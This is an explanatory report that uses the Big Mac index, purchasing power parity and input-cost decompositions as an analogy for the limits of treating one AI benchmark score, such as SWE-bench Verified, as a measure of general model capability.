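# One product as a proxy for a basket: what the Big Mac index shows about relying on one AI benchmark

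## What the Big Mac index and a headline AI benchmark measure

The Big Mac index, published since 1986 by the British weekly *The Economist*, uses the price of a McDonald's burger in each country as a stand-in for prices in general. Readers use it to judge whether a currency is undervalued or overvalued. A headline AI benchmark is a single test whose score people quote as a summary of how capable an AI model is. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. People who quote such a score are doing roughly what readers of the index do, drawing a conclusion about a large collection from one item. This comparison is the report's own analysis, not an established theory in economics or AI research. The burger is the easier case to start with because economists have spent forty years arguing about where it misleads.

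### Exchange rates and baskets

Suppose a basket of goods costs 100 kroner in Denmark and 20 dollars in the United States. The basket costs the same in both countries at an exchange rate of five kroner to the dollar, and that rate is called the purchasing power parity (PPP). The Market Monetarist (2026), an economics blog, gives this example and credits the modern form of the idea to the Swedish economist Gustav Cassel. He developed it during the First World War, when governments had suspended the gold standard and needed to know which exchange rates to return to afterwards.

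The rate banks offer can differ from PPP. If a dollar buys seven kroner at the bank, an American visitor pays about $14.30 for the 100-kroner basket instead of $20. A country's price level is the cost of its whole basket relative to another country's, with both in the same currency. In this example, Denmark's price level is about 71% of the American one.

The usual reason for expecting the two rates to be related is the law of one price, the claim that an identical good sells for the same price everywhere once converted to one currency. Yicai Global's *Is the Renminbi Really Undervalued?* illustrates it with an ounce of silver. If silver costs less in Paris than in New York, traders buy it in Paris and sell it in New York until the difference disappears, which economists call arbitrage.

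Trade pulls silver prices together across countries because silver is cheap to ship. As 柯马克 (2026) points out in *人民币估值究竟处于什么水平？*, a Chinese-language article on the value of the yuan, nobody can ship haircuts, which cost less in Lagos than in Zurich. A burger falls in between. Its beef and wheat are tradable inputs, which companies can ship, so trade pulls their prices together. The cook's labor and the restaurant's space are non-tradable inputs, which McDonald's has to buy where it sells the burger.

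The difference shows up when the burger is replaced with a product that is easier to ship. In *Big Macs Say the Dollar is Way Overvalued*, Steil compared burger prices with those of Apple's iPad mini in August 2026. On average, the dollar was 17% too strong against other currencies based on burger prices, but 6% too weak based on iPad prices. Steil takes the smaller gap as a sign that the law of one price holds better for goods that are cheap to ship. That seems right, though Apple sets its own prices in each country, and its pricing policy could explain part of the smaller gap even if no trader moved a tablet between countries.

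### Why a burger

Pam Woodall, then economics editor of *The Economist*, devised the index as a half-joking illustration of PPP. It first appeared in the 6 September 1986 issue, in a table of thirteen countries. Policymakers at the time feared that the major currencies were badly misvalued, and the magazine wanted to make the subject more "digestible" (quoted in econlife, 2026). The table now covers more than fifty countries and comes out twice a year.

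A full basket would be better, and the World Bank compiles one from the prices of thousands of products, but its figures are slow to appear, while anyone can check today's burger price on a menu. Economy Today's *Τι αποκαλύπτει για την αγοραστική δύναμη ο Δείκτης Big Mac*, a Greek-language account of *The Economist*'s anniversary article, notes that the World Bank publishes its figures only once every three years and that those for 2021 came out in 2024.

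The Big Mac was chosen for two reasons. The first is that McDonald's sells it in many countries and makes it to nearly the same recipe in all of them, so a price difference is unlikely to reflect a difference in the burger. The second is that its price depends on many other prices. More than sixty ingredients and raw materials go into the burger, and as Globes' *Israel leaps to second in "The Economist" Big Mac Index* explains, the price also covers wages, rent, power, transport, advertising and taxes. A change in almost any part of the local economy can therefore affect it.

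Neither property holds perfectly. In *The Big Mac Index at 40 Is More Metaphor Than Measure*, Thiagarajan (2026) grants that the burger comes surprisingly close to a basket, but notes that recipes vary with local taste and that McDonald's sells itself as a premium brand in some countries and a budget one in others. The same burger may therefore be a treat in one city and the cheapest hot meal available in another.

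### The raw calculation

The index needs two menu prices and one market exchange rate:

- implied exchange rate = local price ÷ US price
- gap = (implied exchange rate ÷ market exchange rate) − 1

In the July 2026 edition of the Big Mac index, a Big Mac cost $6.22 in the United States and 500 yen in Japan, according to econlife. The two burgers would cost the same at an implied rate of 80.4 yen to the dollar (500 ÷ 6.22). The market rate was 162.13, so by this measure the yen was 50.4% undervalued against the dollar (80.4 ÷ 162.13 − 1 = −0.504).

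That percentage means the yen would have to double in value, not rise by half, for the two burgers to cost the same at current menu prices. Alternatively, the Japanese burger could go up to about 1,008 yen at the current exchange rate. This calculation can't be used to predict which of these will happen, if either does. The same method applies to overvalued currencies. CTech's *Israel has the world's second most expensive Big Mac* puts the Swiss burger at $9.04, 45% above the American price, so the franc is 45% overvalued.

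Published accounts of the same edition disagree about China. The Market Monetarist gives a gap of 31%, Steil 37%. The figures from *The Economist*'s anniversary article, as Economy Today reports them, support Steil's figure. Burgers that cost $100 in America cost 426 yuan in China, while $100 bought 677 yuan on the currency market. The implied rate is 4.26 yuan to the dollar and the market rate 6.77, a gap of 37%. Econlife's dollar price for the Chinese burger, $3.92, gives the same result. For 31% to be right, that burger would have to cost about $4.29, and nobody reports such a price.

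In *The Renminbi Appears to be Undervalued by 30 Percent*, Setser (2026) also estimates the yuan's undervaluation, but without using burger prices. Setser started from China's current account, the record of its trade and income flows with the rest of the world, and calculated how far the yuan would have to move to reduce the surplus to a normal size. This method and the burger index measure different things, so the closeness of Setser's 30% to 31% doesn't confirm the burger figure.

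Every currency's gap depends on the American price as much as on the local one. 柯马克 also arrives at 37% for China, but for January 2026, using a Chinese price of 25.50 yuan, a market rate of 7.0 yuan to the dollar and an American price of $5.80. econlife gives the American price that month as $6.12, which would widen the gap to 40%.

The choice of product matters more. Geoff Yu, a strategist at Bank of New York Mellon, has built an index from the price of katsu curry at CoCo Ichibanya, a Japanese restaurant chain with branches abroad, arguing that people eat Big Macs far more in the West than in the East. *New ‘Katsu Curry Index’ aims to show how weak the yen really* (Tajitsu, 2026) reports the results for a day in August when a dollar bought 159.05 yen. Big Mac prices implied a rate of 80.30 yen to the dollar and curry prices 62.18, which makes the yen about 50% undervalued by the first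 measure and 61% by the second. Both show an undervalued yen, but the choice of dish changes the estimate by a substantial eleven percentage points.

One company's decision can also move the result. McDonald's Israel raised the price of a Big Mac from 20 to 23 shekels in February 2026. The increase, together with a stronger shekel, moved Israel from eighth to second in the ranking in six months. Globes concludes that the index is an indicator and not a verdict.

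*The Economist* presents the gap as a guide to whether currencies stand at their correct level. The Market Monetarist argues that the index is a poor currency signal but a rather good measure of how expensive one country is relative to another. Richer countries tend to be more expensive anyway, so since 2011 the magazine has also published a version that adjusts for income. The part of the idea that carries over to AI is the use of the burger to estimate the price level.

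### How a test score becomes a headline

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking. SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024. Its 500 tasks are a hand-checked selection from an older academic benchmark. Each task is a real problem that someone reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. The model receives the report and the project's code from before human programmers fixed the problem, and it writes a change to the code. The tester then runs automatic checks that the model has not seen. Checks that failed because of the problem must now pass, and checks that passed before must still pass. The score is the share of the 500 tasks that meet both conditions.

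To run this test, the tester has to write instructions for the model, give it software for opening files and running commands, choose an effort setting (roughly, how much work the model does before it answers) and limit how much computing it can use. These choices make up the test setup, and two testers with different setups can get different scores from the same model on the same tasks.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 is a fairly typical example of how a benchmark score is presented and then used, though the company has released stronger models since. The first chart showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the model led its competitors with 80.9%. A table further down listed results on other tests, such as science questions and operating a computer. A journalist with room for one figure will probably take the one from the chart. That figure represents roughly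 four hundred successful repairs to Python projects, but by the time it reaches a headline or a purchasing memo, it has become a statement about how good the model is overall. A buyer who wants the model to review contracts or translate Danish may rely on it, although no task in the benchmark involves either.

This inference has some basis, because models that do well on one test often do well on others, much as countries with expensive burgers often have expensive haircuts. Some evaluators combine many benchmarks into one number, called a capability index, which is the closest AI equivalent to pricing a whole basket. But a single benchmark score, like the price of a Big Mac, is quick to obtain and easy to remember.

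### Two ways of lining up the comparison

In the comparison *across models*, each AI model corresponds to a country. The benchmark corresponds to the burger, and the full range of tasks people might want a model to do corresponds to the basket. A model's score stands in for its general capability, as the price of a burger stands in for a country's price level.

The analogy between the Big Mac index and an AI benchmark is imperfect in two ways. First, prices have a natural zero, so a $6 burger costs twice as much as a $3 one, but a model that scores 80% is not twice as capable as one that scores 40%, because the percentage depends on how hard the benchmark's tasks are and cannot go above 100. Second, the index compares its implied exchange rate with a market rate that banks quote every day, but there is no market rate for a model's general capability. A claim that a score "overvalues" a model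 therefore needs evidence from other tests or from actual work.

In the comparison *across places*, the model stays the same, and the counterpart of a country is a place where people use the model. That place can be an actual country, or a hospital or law firm with its own wages, languages and rules. The counterpart of the burger is now an accepted result, which is a piece of AI work that passes the user's own check and goes into use. Access to the model is the tradable input, since a developer can sell it over the internet at one list price. The local costs are whatever else a user has to spend to get usable work, and the largest may well be the time of someone competent to check it.

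A model's benchmark score is the same in every city, but the cost of using the model can differ widely. Suppose a law firm in Zurich and another in Jakarta each pay $2 for a model to summarise a contract, and a lawyer at each firm spends half an hour checking the summary. If the lawyer's time costs $100 an hour in Zurich and $10 in Jakarta, the checked summary costs $52 in Zurich and $7 in Jakarta. If the model is weaker in Indonesian and only half its summaries pass the check, each accepted summary in Jakarta costs $14.

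| Big Mac index | Across models | Across places |
|---|---|---|
| Country | An AI model | A place where people use one model |
| Big Mac | The headline benchmark | An accepted result |
| Price of a Big Mac | The model's score | Full cost of an accepted result |
| Basket | All the tasks people might want a model to do | All the work people there want from the model |
| Price level | General capability | How dear usable AI work is there |
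| Tradable input | No close counterpart | Access to the model at a common list price |
| Non-tradable input | No close counterpart | Local costs, such as an expert's time for checking |
| Market exchange rate | No counterpart | Converts local costs into one currency |

Mixing the two comparisons leads to mistakes because they require opposite treatment of the model's surroundings. Someone ranking models wants the surroundings held constant. If one model had better tools during the test than another, part of the difference in their scores comes from the tools, and the tester should remove that part. The law firm in Jakarta has already chosen its model and needs to know about the surroundings. A figure that averaged away its lawyers' wages and the model's trouble with Indonesian would no longer describe the firm's costs.

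## Deciding what the single number has to stand in for

Whether the price of a Big Mac is a good proxy depends on what people want to learn from it. Some readers of the index want to know whether a currency's exchange rate ought to be higher or lower. Others want to know a country's price level, or how expensive it is. A cheap burger in Shanghai is good evidence that a visitor's dollars will buy a lot there, but much weaker evidence that the yuan should rise.

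### Burgers and tablets

In Steil's August 2026 comparison, the dollar was 17% too strong by Big Mac prices and 6% too weak by iPad mini prices. The gap was wider for China, where the yuan was 37% undervalued by Big Mac prices and slightly overvalued by iPad mini prices.

Burgers and tablets already gave different results in January 2015, when Steil and Walker's *Move Over Big Mac* put the dollar at 19% overvalued in burgers and 5% overvalued in tablets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Dollar Undervalued on CFR Mini Mac Index* (2025) gives 24% overvalued in burgers and 3% undervalued in tablets. The dollar looks stronger in burgers both times, by 14 percentage points in the first comparison and 27 in the second. That is what one would expect if America is simply an expensive country. The World Bank's *International Comparison Program 2021 Global Highlights*, which reports a worldwide price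 survey, ranks it ninth most expensive in the world, with prices 58% above the average.

The tablet is the better test of the law of one price because traders can move it between markets, much as they do silver. If iPad minis, like burgers, were far cheaper in Shanghai than in New York, travellers could carry them to New York in their luggage and sell them at a profit. Nobody can do that with burgers, so burger prices can differ for decades even when trade works well. A large and lasting difference in tablet prices would suggest that something, perhaps a tariff, was obstructing trade.

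Taxes complicate the comparison a little because Apple's advertised prices include value-added tax in countries that charge it, while its American prices leave out sales tax. Steil and Walker removed the value-added tax in *The New Geo-Graphics iPad Mini Index Should Calm Talk of Currency Wars* and found that an iPad mini cost 5.6% more in China than in America in 2013.

A product can fit the law of one price well and still be a poor guide to whether a currency is misvalued. In May 2013 Apple raised its Japanese iPad prices by 15%, and a spokesman attributed the increase to exchange rates. If Apple always adjusted its prices fully and immediately, iPads would cost the same everywhere at any exchange rate, and the tablet index could never reveal a misvalued currency. In practice Apple adjusts more slowly or less completely. When the dollar rose by nearly 20% between May 2014 and early 2015,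 iPad prices implied that it had gone from cheap to expensive against most major currencies.

Economists can also judge a currency by the country's current account instead of by prices, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) does. Setser explains the calculation for China. The IMF considers a surplus of about 0.8% of GDP normal for China in 2025, after adjusting for the business cycle. The reported surplus was 3.8%, three percentage points higher. The IMF's work implies that a 7% move in the exchange rate changes the surplus by one point, so the yuan is 21% undervalued. Setser thinks the true surplus is about 5.5% of GDP, which would make the yuan 33% undervalued.

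Steil objects that this leaves out Chinese households, which would like to hold more of their wealth abroad but can't because of capital controls. If Beijing lifted the controls, households would sell yuan to buy foreign assets, and the currency might fall. The yuan could therefore be too cheap to balance trade under today's controls, yet more expensive than it would be without them. Anyone asking whether a currency is misvalued has to specify what value they are comparing it with.

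Setser cites the burger's 37% as support for a large undervaluation, but the support is weak. A Chinese burger would probably be cheap even if China's trade were balanced, because wages and rents, which make up part of its price, are lower there.

Those local costs are an advantage when measuring how expensive a country is. A family in Shanghai pays for rent, haircuts and restaurant meals as well as tablets, so a measure of its cost of living has to reflect local wages somehow. 柯马克 calculates that China's economy-wide price level in 2025 was 48% of America's. Steil's figures from August 2026 imply 63% by burger prices and slightly more than 100% by tablet prices. The burger estimate is about 15 points too high and the tablet estimate more than 50, though the dates don't match exactly and this is only one country.

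### How statisticians build the whole basket

The figures for whole economies come from the International Comparison Program (ICP), which the World Bank coordinates. Each participating country first divides its GDP into 155 World Bank categories, called basic headings, according to what the money buys. The headings, one of which is rice, cover household shopping, government services and investment.

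Statisticians then collect prices for a common list of precisely defined products. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* methodology gives the example of two kinds of rice. Statisticians divide the price of each kind in one country by its price in another, then take the geometric mean of the two ratios to get a PPP for rice alone.

Combining the headings is harder because people in different countries buy different things. The Economist's *What Donald Trump can learn from the Big Mac index* points out that even McDonald's sells congee and boba tea in China but not in America. To account for this, the ICP weights the headings by each country's spending.

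Suppose food costs the same in countries A and B, but services cost half as much in B. People in A spend $50 of every $100 on services, and people in B spend $20. A basket that people in A buy for $100 would cost $75 in B, so B's price level is 75% of A's. A basket that people in B buy for $100 would cost $120 in A, so by this measure B's price level is 83% of A's. Both answers are correct, and they differ because people in the two countries buy different mixes of food and services. The ICP takes the geometric mean, about 79%. It then adds indirect comparisons through other countries, so the result for A and B depends slightly on which other countries take part.

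Some headings have no usable prices. For government services, the ICP compares the pay of selected public employees and adjusts for differences in productivity. For housing, it compares rents in some regions and the number and quality of homes in others. For exports and imports, it uses the market exchange rate because collecting prices would cost too much. The ICP's figures are therefore also estimates, though they rest on far more evidence than the price of one menu item.

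The World Bank warns against using PPPs to judge whether a currency is undervalued or overvalued, even though its own PPPs are based on a much larger basket than a single burger. So the burger's weakness as a currency signal does not come only from its being one product. Our World in Data, which republishes the Bank's price levels, passes on the Bank's advice to use them for comparing countries but not for strict rankings. The Bank's own list of the most expensive economies is slightly inconsistent with that advice.

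### Three possible baskets for AI

The ICP's statisticians don't have to decide how important rice or housing is, because national accounts record how much each country spends on them. They also have money as a unit that everyone accepts. AI evaluators have no agreed record of all the work that people want from models, and no agreed unit for how well a model does it. People who talk about a model's general capability may mean any of at least three things.

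One is a trait inferred from many test scores. Because those scores tend to rise and fall together, evaluators can estimate an underlying ability from them, much as an IQ test does for people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks in this way in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its basic equation is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α shows how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that together best fit all its scores.

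Nobody sets the weights by hand in this method, but Epoch AI still has to choose the benchmarks. It says it looks for diverse, economically valuable and widely used benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. A different collection could produce a somewhat different trait. Epoch also notes that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very good in its own field.

The second possible basket is a list of tasks that someone has chosen and weighted, such as OpenAI's benchmark GDPval. The essay *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* describes GDPval as an attempt at a representative sample of knowledge work, in which graders compare AI and human work without knowing which is which. This kind of basket comes closest to the ICP's approach, but the choice of weights can decide the winner. Suppose model A scores 90% on programming and 60% on translation, while model B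 scores 70% and 85%. If programming counts for 70% of the total and translation for 30%, A wins by 81 to 74.5. If the weights are reversed, B wins by 80.5 to 69. The ICP faces a similar problem with countries A and B, but it can look up what each country spends.

The third is usefulness in one workplace. For the law firm in Jakarta, the basket is the work its lawyers would give to a model, and the firm can see from its own records how much of each kind there is. A model that specialises in Indonesian contracts could be the firm's best choice and still rank low on an index of general capability. The drawback is that the firm's results are little help in predicting how the same model would perform in a hospital.

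A benchmark can suit one of these targets but not another. SWE-bench Verified may be a good guide for a company that maintains websites built with Django, but it is a very poor sample of all knowledge work. How well it tracks the inferred trait depends on how closely its scores follow those on other benchmarks, which evaluators can test.

### Whether capability has a unit

After choosing a basket, we still need a way to measure differences within it. Prices have a consistent unit, since the sixth dollar of a burger's price is worth the same as the first. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no unit like this. One point on a benchmark may reflect a large improvement at one part of the scale and a trivial one at another.

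Part of the reason is that test designers decide how hard the questions are. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level but barely detects differences elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a larger range of ability but has few questions at each level. The same two models might score 30% and 70% on the first test and 48% and 52% on the second, and neither gap is the true difference in their ability.

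*AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more of them. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that happens to solve 60 similar problems, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Epoch can reasonably reply that the capability values it infers from benchmark percentages may be evenly spaced even if the percentages aren't. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The scale is arbitrary, like Celsius, and Epoch set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch also doesn't claim that other things people care about rise in step with the index.

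Lewis answers that the equal steps come from the logistic curve that Epoch assumes. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve would not change the overall picture much. The bigger problem is the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched. It is hard to see why chess puzzles and science questions should share a curve. Without this assumption, the scores can still rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

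Even a familiar unit such as minutes doesn't settle how to measure a model's ability. The research group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, two of Anthropic's older models. In minutes, the gain between them is larger than all the progress that led up to Opus 4.5. But Epoch reported that, when its index launched, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly five points on the index. By that rule, the same gain is worth six or seven points, about a third of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

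Another proposal is to count how often one model beats another, as chess ratings do. The unit, the odds of winning, then has a clear meaning. Lewis points out that the best chess programs never lose to a human, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. The odds of winning measure ability well only when winning is what people care about.

A buyer who only wants the better of two models may not need a unit. One commenter on *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* notes that exam marks help sort people into suitable jobs, even if they are a crude measure of skill. That seems a fair defence of using benchmarks to rank models, provided the test resembles the buyer's work. But a ranking does not help someone who wants to know whether progress is slowing, or whether a new model is enough better to justify twice the price.

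Those questions are easier to answer when the target is narrow enough to have its own unit. The essay suggests measuring how much faster people work with AI help, or how much profit an AI agent makes. The Jakarta firm could use the dollar cost of an accepted contract summary. If that cost fell from $14 to $7, the firm would know it was saving $7 per summary, but not whether the model had become twice as capable.

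## Splitting the burger's price into shipped and local inputs

How well a burger represents a country's prices depends on how its own price divides between tradable and non-tradable inputs. Parsley and Wei estimated this split in *A Prism into the PPP Puzzles* (2006; published in the *Economic Journal* in 2007), using prices from 34 countries between 1990 and 2002.

### Working back from the menu price

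Parsley and Wei took burger prices from *The Economist* and matched them with the prices of eight inputs from the Economist Intelligence Unit's survey of living costs in major cities. Five of the inputs were tradable (beef, bread, cheese, lettuce and onions) and three were non-tradable (labor, rent and electricity).

They assumed that every Big Mac uses the same amount of each input, wherever McDonald's makes it. The price in any country is then a simple sum:

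burger price = (amount of beef × local beef price) + (amount of labor × local wage) + …

The amounts are unknown, but they can be estimated from price differences between countries. Suppose two countries have the same input prices except that wages are $10 an hour higher in one of them, and its burger costs $1 more. A burger must then take a tenth of an hour of work. A regression makes this comparison for all eight inputs at once, here using 318 observations. The labor estimate is about five and a half minutes of paid work per burger. To turn the amounts into shares, Parsley and Wei multiplied each one by the input's average price and divided the result by the average price of a burger.

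| Input | Share of the burger's price |
|---|---|
| Bread | 12.1% |
| Cheese | 9.4% |
| Beef | 9.0% |
| Lettuce and onions | 1.2% |
| Labor | 45.6% |
| Electricity | 5.1% |
| Rent | 4.6% |
| Unexplained | 13.1% |

The three non-tradable inputs add up to 55% of the price and 64% of its explained part.

The labor share looks too high. In *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through*, Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2021) compared about 10,000 American McDonald's restaurants and found that a Big Mac cost about 3% more where wages were 10% higher, which suggests a labor share of about 30%. The company's accounts for 2025 give a similar figure. Restaurants that McDonald's runs itself had sales of $9.69 billion, of which 30% went to payroll, 31% to food and paper, and 24% to occupancy and other operating expenses (edgar.tools, *MCDONALDS CORP*).

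Yet payroll and occupancy together come to 54% of sales, almost the same as Parsley and Wei's 55% for all non-tradables. The most likely explanation is that their regression counted some of the restaurants' other local costs as labor. Wages and rents tend to be high in the same places, and the closest thing to restaurant rent in the survey was the rent of a two-bedroom apartment. The match is only rough, because the accounts cover the whole menu and some of the "other" expenses may not be local. Still, the error calculation below uses only the total, which seems about right.

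Parsley and Wei could not observe McDonald's profit margin, which they consider probably the most serious gap in their data. If the company charges a larger margin in rich countries, where wages are also higher, the regression's estimate of labor's share will include part of that margin.

The ingredient prices come from supermarkets, so they also cover local costs such as cashiers and shelves. *Accounting for Real Exchange Rates Using Micro-Data* (Crucini and Landry, 2017) puts the local share of the price at 36% for butter and 52% for lettuce. Some of what the regression attributes to tradable food may therefore be local too, which would make 55% a lower bound. But McDonald's doesn't buy its ingredients at supermarkets, so it is hard to say how much to add.

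The assumption of a fixed recipe is easier to defend. Ashenfelter and Jurajda note that the chain's detailed operating manual leaves restaurants little room to vary how much labor they use. They also found no sign that restaurants installed touch-screen ordering in response to minimum wage increases. But wages differ much less within the United States than between Zurich and Jakarta, and a restaurant in Jakarta may well employ more people than one in Zurich to serve the same number of burgers.

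### How quickly price gaps close

If trade brings the prices of tradable inputs closer together, price gaps between countries should close faster for beef than for rent. Parsley and Wei tested this by estimating how much of a price gap closes within a year. For the burger, the estimate was about 33%, so half of a gap closes in 1.8 years.

The median half-life was 1.2 years for the tradable inputs and 3.6 years for the non-tradable ones, so the burger's half-life falls between them, as expected for a mixture. The two groups overlap, though, since gaps in bread prices and gaps in wages both had a half-life of 2.4 years. Parsley and Wei also tried models in which small gaps can persist because nobody would profit from trading them away. The half-lives were somewhat shorter, but their order stayed the same.

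These half-lives are shorter than those in studies of whole price indexes, for which *The Purchasing Power Parity Puzzle* (Rogoff, 1996) reports a consensus of three to five years. Parsley and Wei allowed each country to have its own long-run price gap, and the half-life measures how quickly prices return to that gap, so a short half-life doesn't mean that burgers will soon cost the same everywhere. If a Swiss burger normally costs 40% more than an American one and the difference rises to 60%, it will tend to fall back toward 40% rather than zero.

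Another version of the analysis required every country to converge on the same long-run gap. The share of the burger gap that closed each year fell from 33% to 7%, which implies a half-life of about nine years, and wages did not converge at all. This version is known to exaggerate how long gaps last, but it suggests that much of the difference in burger prices is permanent.

Between 1990 and 2002, the spread of prices across countries shrank by an average of 8% for the tradable inputs and grew by 10% for the non-tradable ones. For the burger, it grew by 6%. More trade in beef and cheese did not make burger prices more alike, because local costs diverged.

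### How closely burgers follow consumer prices

Parsley and Wei also checked whether burger prices behave like a broader set of prices. For each of the 561 pairs among their 34 countries, they calculated the real exchange rate, which is the market exchange rate adjusted for prices in the two countries. They did this once with burger prices and once with consumer price indexes.

Parsley and Wei then tested whether the correlation between the two rates was above 0.65. It was in 74% of pairs when they compared levels and in 80% when they compared year-to-year changes. Only 343 pairs (61%) passed both tests. They conclude that the burger rate behaves very much like the consumer price rate and that McDonald's pricing policy does not drive it.

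That conclusion seems a little generous, partly because 39% of the pairs failed at least one test. Also, both real exchange rates contain the same market exchange rate, so some of the correlation between them is automatic. As Rogoff points out, the market exchange rate generally moves much more than prices do. If the yen loses 20% against the dollar in a year while Japanese and American prices stay the same, both measures fall by 20%, and so would one based on umbrellas or cinema tickets.

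The test also doesn't show whether burger prices accurately reflect a country's price level. A consumer price index is set to 100 in a base year, so it shows how much prices have risen since then but not whether Denmark is more expensive than Poland. Burger prices could make every poor country look 10 points too expensive and still pass both tests.

Parsley and Wei also separated the inputs to re-examine a 1999 finding by the economist Charles Engel that the prices of traded goods explained almost all movements in America's real exchange rates. They found that this did not hold in general. Tradable inputs accounted for more than 80% of the movement in fewer than 40% of cases, and they mattered more where the market exchange rate was volatile.

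Using prices for 301 goods and services in 123 cities, Crucini and Landry attribute 71% of the variation in real exchange rates to local inputs and 17% to traded ones. They say their result differs from Engel's partly because his data grouped groceries and restaurant meals together as traded food, although a restaurant meal consists mostly of local costs. They also argue that Engel's formula attributed movements shared by traded and nontraded goods to traded goods alone.

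### Why local inputs cost less in poorer countries

A burger's local inputs distort the index because their costs differ between countries. The standard explanation for these differences is the Balassa-Samuelson effect, which Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson each described in 1964. In richer countries, high productivity in traded goods raises wages throughout the economy, which makes non-tradables more expensive.

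Suppose toys sell for $3 each on the world market and labor is the only cost of making them. An American factory worker makes ten toys an hour, and a worker in a poorer country makes three. Competition among employers pushes the hourly wage up to the value of what a worker produces, which is $30 in America and $9 in the poorer country.

A barber can cut two heads of hair an hour in either country. An American barber could earn $30 an hour in a toy factory, so a barbershop has to pay about the same, and a haircut costs $15. In the poorer country, a toy factory would pay a barber $9 an hour, so a haircut costs $4.50. The American haircut costs more because American factory workers are more productive.

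Kikuchi (2026), in *Balassa–Samuelson in the Long Run*, sets out the same reasoning in equations. If *n* is the cost of local inputs relative to America, then:

n = relative productivity in traded goods ÷ relative productivity in non-traded goods

In the example, the poorer country's productivity is 0.3 times the American level in toys and equal to it in haircuts, so *n* is 0.3. If its barbers were also 0.3 times as productive as American ones, *n* would be 1 and haircuts would cost $15 in both countries. So in this model, services are cheaper in a poorer country only if it is further behind in traded goods than in services.

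The example also shows why a country becomes more expensive as its economy grows. If its factory workers learn to make six toys an hour, wages rise to $18 and a haircut costs $9, while the price of a toy stays at $3. The overall price level rises even though there is no problem with the currency.

Rogoff describes a rival explanation, in which workers in rich countries earn more because they have more machinery and buildings to work with. Services need a lot of labor, so higher wages make them more expensive. Both explanations make *n* less than 1 in poorer countries and imply the same error for the burger.

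The evidence supports the general pattern better than the details. Rogoff compared 100 countries in 1990 and found that prices were clearly higher in richer ones, but the relationship was much weaker when he looked only at rich countries or only at poor ones. Japan is the classic example that fits the theory, because productivity grew much faster in its factories than in its services and the yen appreciated in real terms for decades. Studies of other industrial countries gave mixed results.

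Kikuchi traces some of the confusion to the choice of comparison country. In a sample of 33 countries, the estimated effect was positive when the comparison country was Germany or Britain, but slightly negative when it was America. After Kikuchi adjusted for shocks that affect all countries in the same year, the effect was consistently positive.

Its size is harder to predict from productivity. When Kikuchi put actual productivity figures into standard trade models, the predicted changes in real exchange rates were only a fraction of the actual changes, and for some countries they went in the wrong direction. Predictions were good when the model used actual wages instead. The models therefore seem to go wrong in predicting wages from productivity, while their link from wages to prices holds up well. Local labor and rent costs are a better guide to *n* for a particular country than productivity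 is.

### How large the error is

We can now calculate how far a single product will miss the price level of a whole basket. Suppose tradable inputs cost the same everywhere and local inputs cost *n* times as much as in America. Take a product that costs $1 in America, of which a share *a* pays for local inputs. Abroad, the tradable part still costs 1 − a and the local part costs a × n, so:

product's price abroad = 1 − a + an

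If local inputs make up a share *b* of the whole basket, the same reasoning gives 1 − b + bn. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the error:

error = (a − b)(n − 1)

The error is zero only if one of the two brackets is zero. A single product therefore gives the basket's exact price level only if it has the same local share as the basket, or if local costs are the same in both countries.

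In the poorer country from the toy example, where *n* is 0.3, the basket costs 0.51 of its American price if local inputs make up 70% of it. A burger, with a local share of 0.55, costs 0.615 of its American price, so it makes the country look about ten points more expensive than it is. The table adds a car, a restaurant meal, a haircut and a tablet. The local shares for the first three are Crucini and Landry's, and the tablet's is an assumption.

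| Product | Local share | Price abroad (America = 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 0.10 | 0.930 | +0.420 |
| Compact car | 0.17 | 0.881 | +0.371 |
| Burger | 0.55 | 0.615 | +0.105 |
| Whole basket | 0.70 | 0.510 | 0 |
| Restaurant meal | 0.75 | 0.475 | −0.035 |
| Haircut | 0.85 | 0.405 | −0.105 |

The burger comes much closer to the basket than the tablet does, as in the Chinese prices discussed earlier. A restaurant meal would come closer still. A haircut misses by as much as the burger but in the other direction, so an index based half on burgers and half on haircuts would match this basket exactly. Collecting burger prices from more restaurants would not reduce the error, which comes from the burger's mix of shipped and local inputs.

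In countries with higher local costs than America, the burger instead understates the basket's price. If *n* is 1.5, the basket costs 1.35 and the burger 1.275. As long as the burger's local share is below the basket's, it understates how far a country's prices are from America's, whether they are higher or lower.

The burger works less well as a currency signal. In the example with *n* at 0.3, its price is 0.615, so the currency would look 38.5% undervalued on the raw index. But every tradable input costs the same as in America, so traders have no bargain to exploit and trade puts no pressure on the exchange rate. The whole basket would be even more misleading, since it would make the currency look 49% undervalued. A product that matches the basket more closely is a better guide to the price level but, in this case, a worse guide to the currency.

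A burger price of 0.615 could also arise if the currency were 38.5% too cheap and every input, tradable or local, cost 0.615 of its American price. We can't distinguish the two cases from the burger's price alone, but we could by adding the price of a tablet, which would be 0.93 in the first case and 0.615 in the second.

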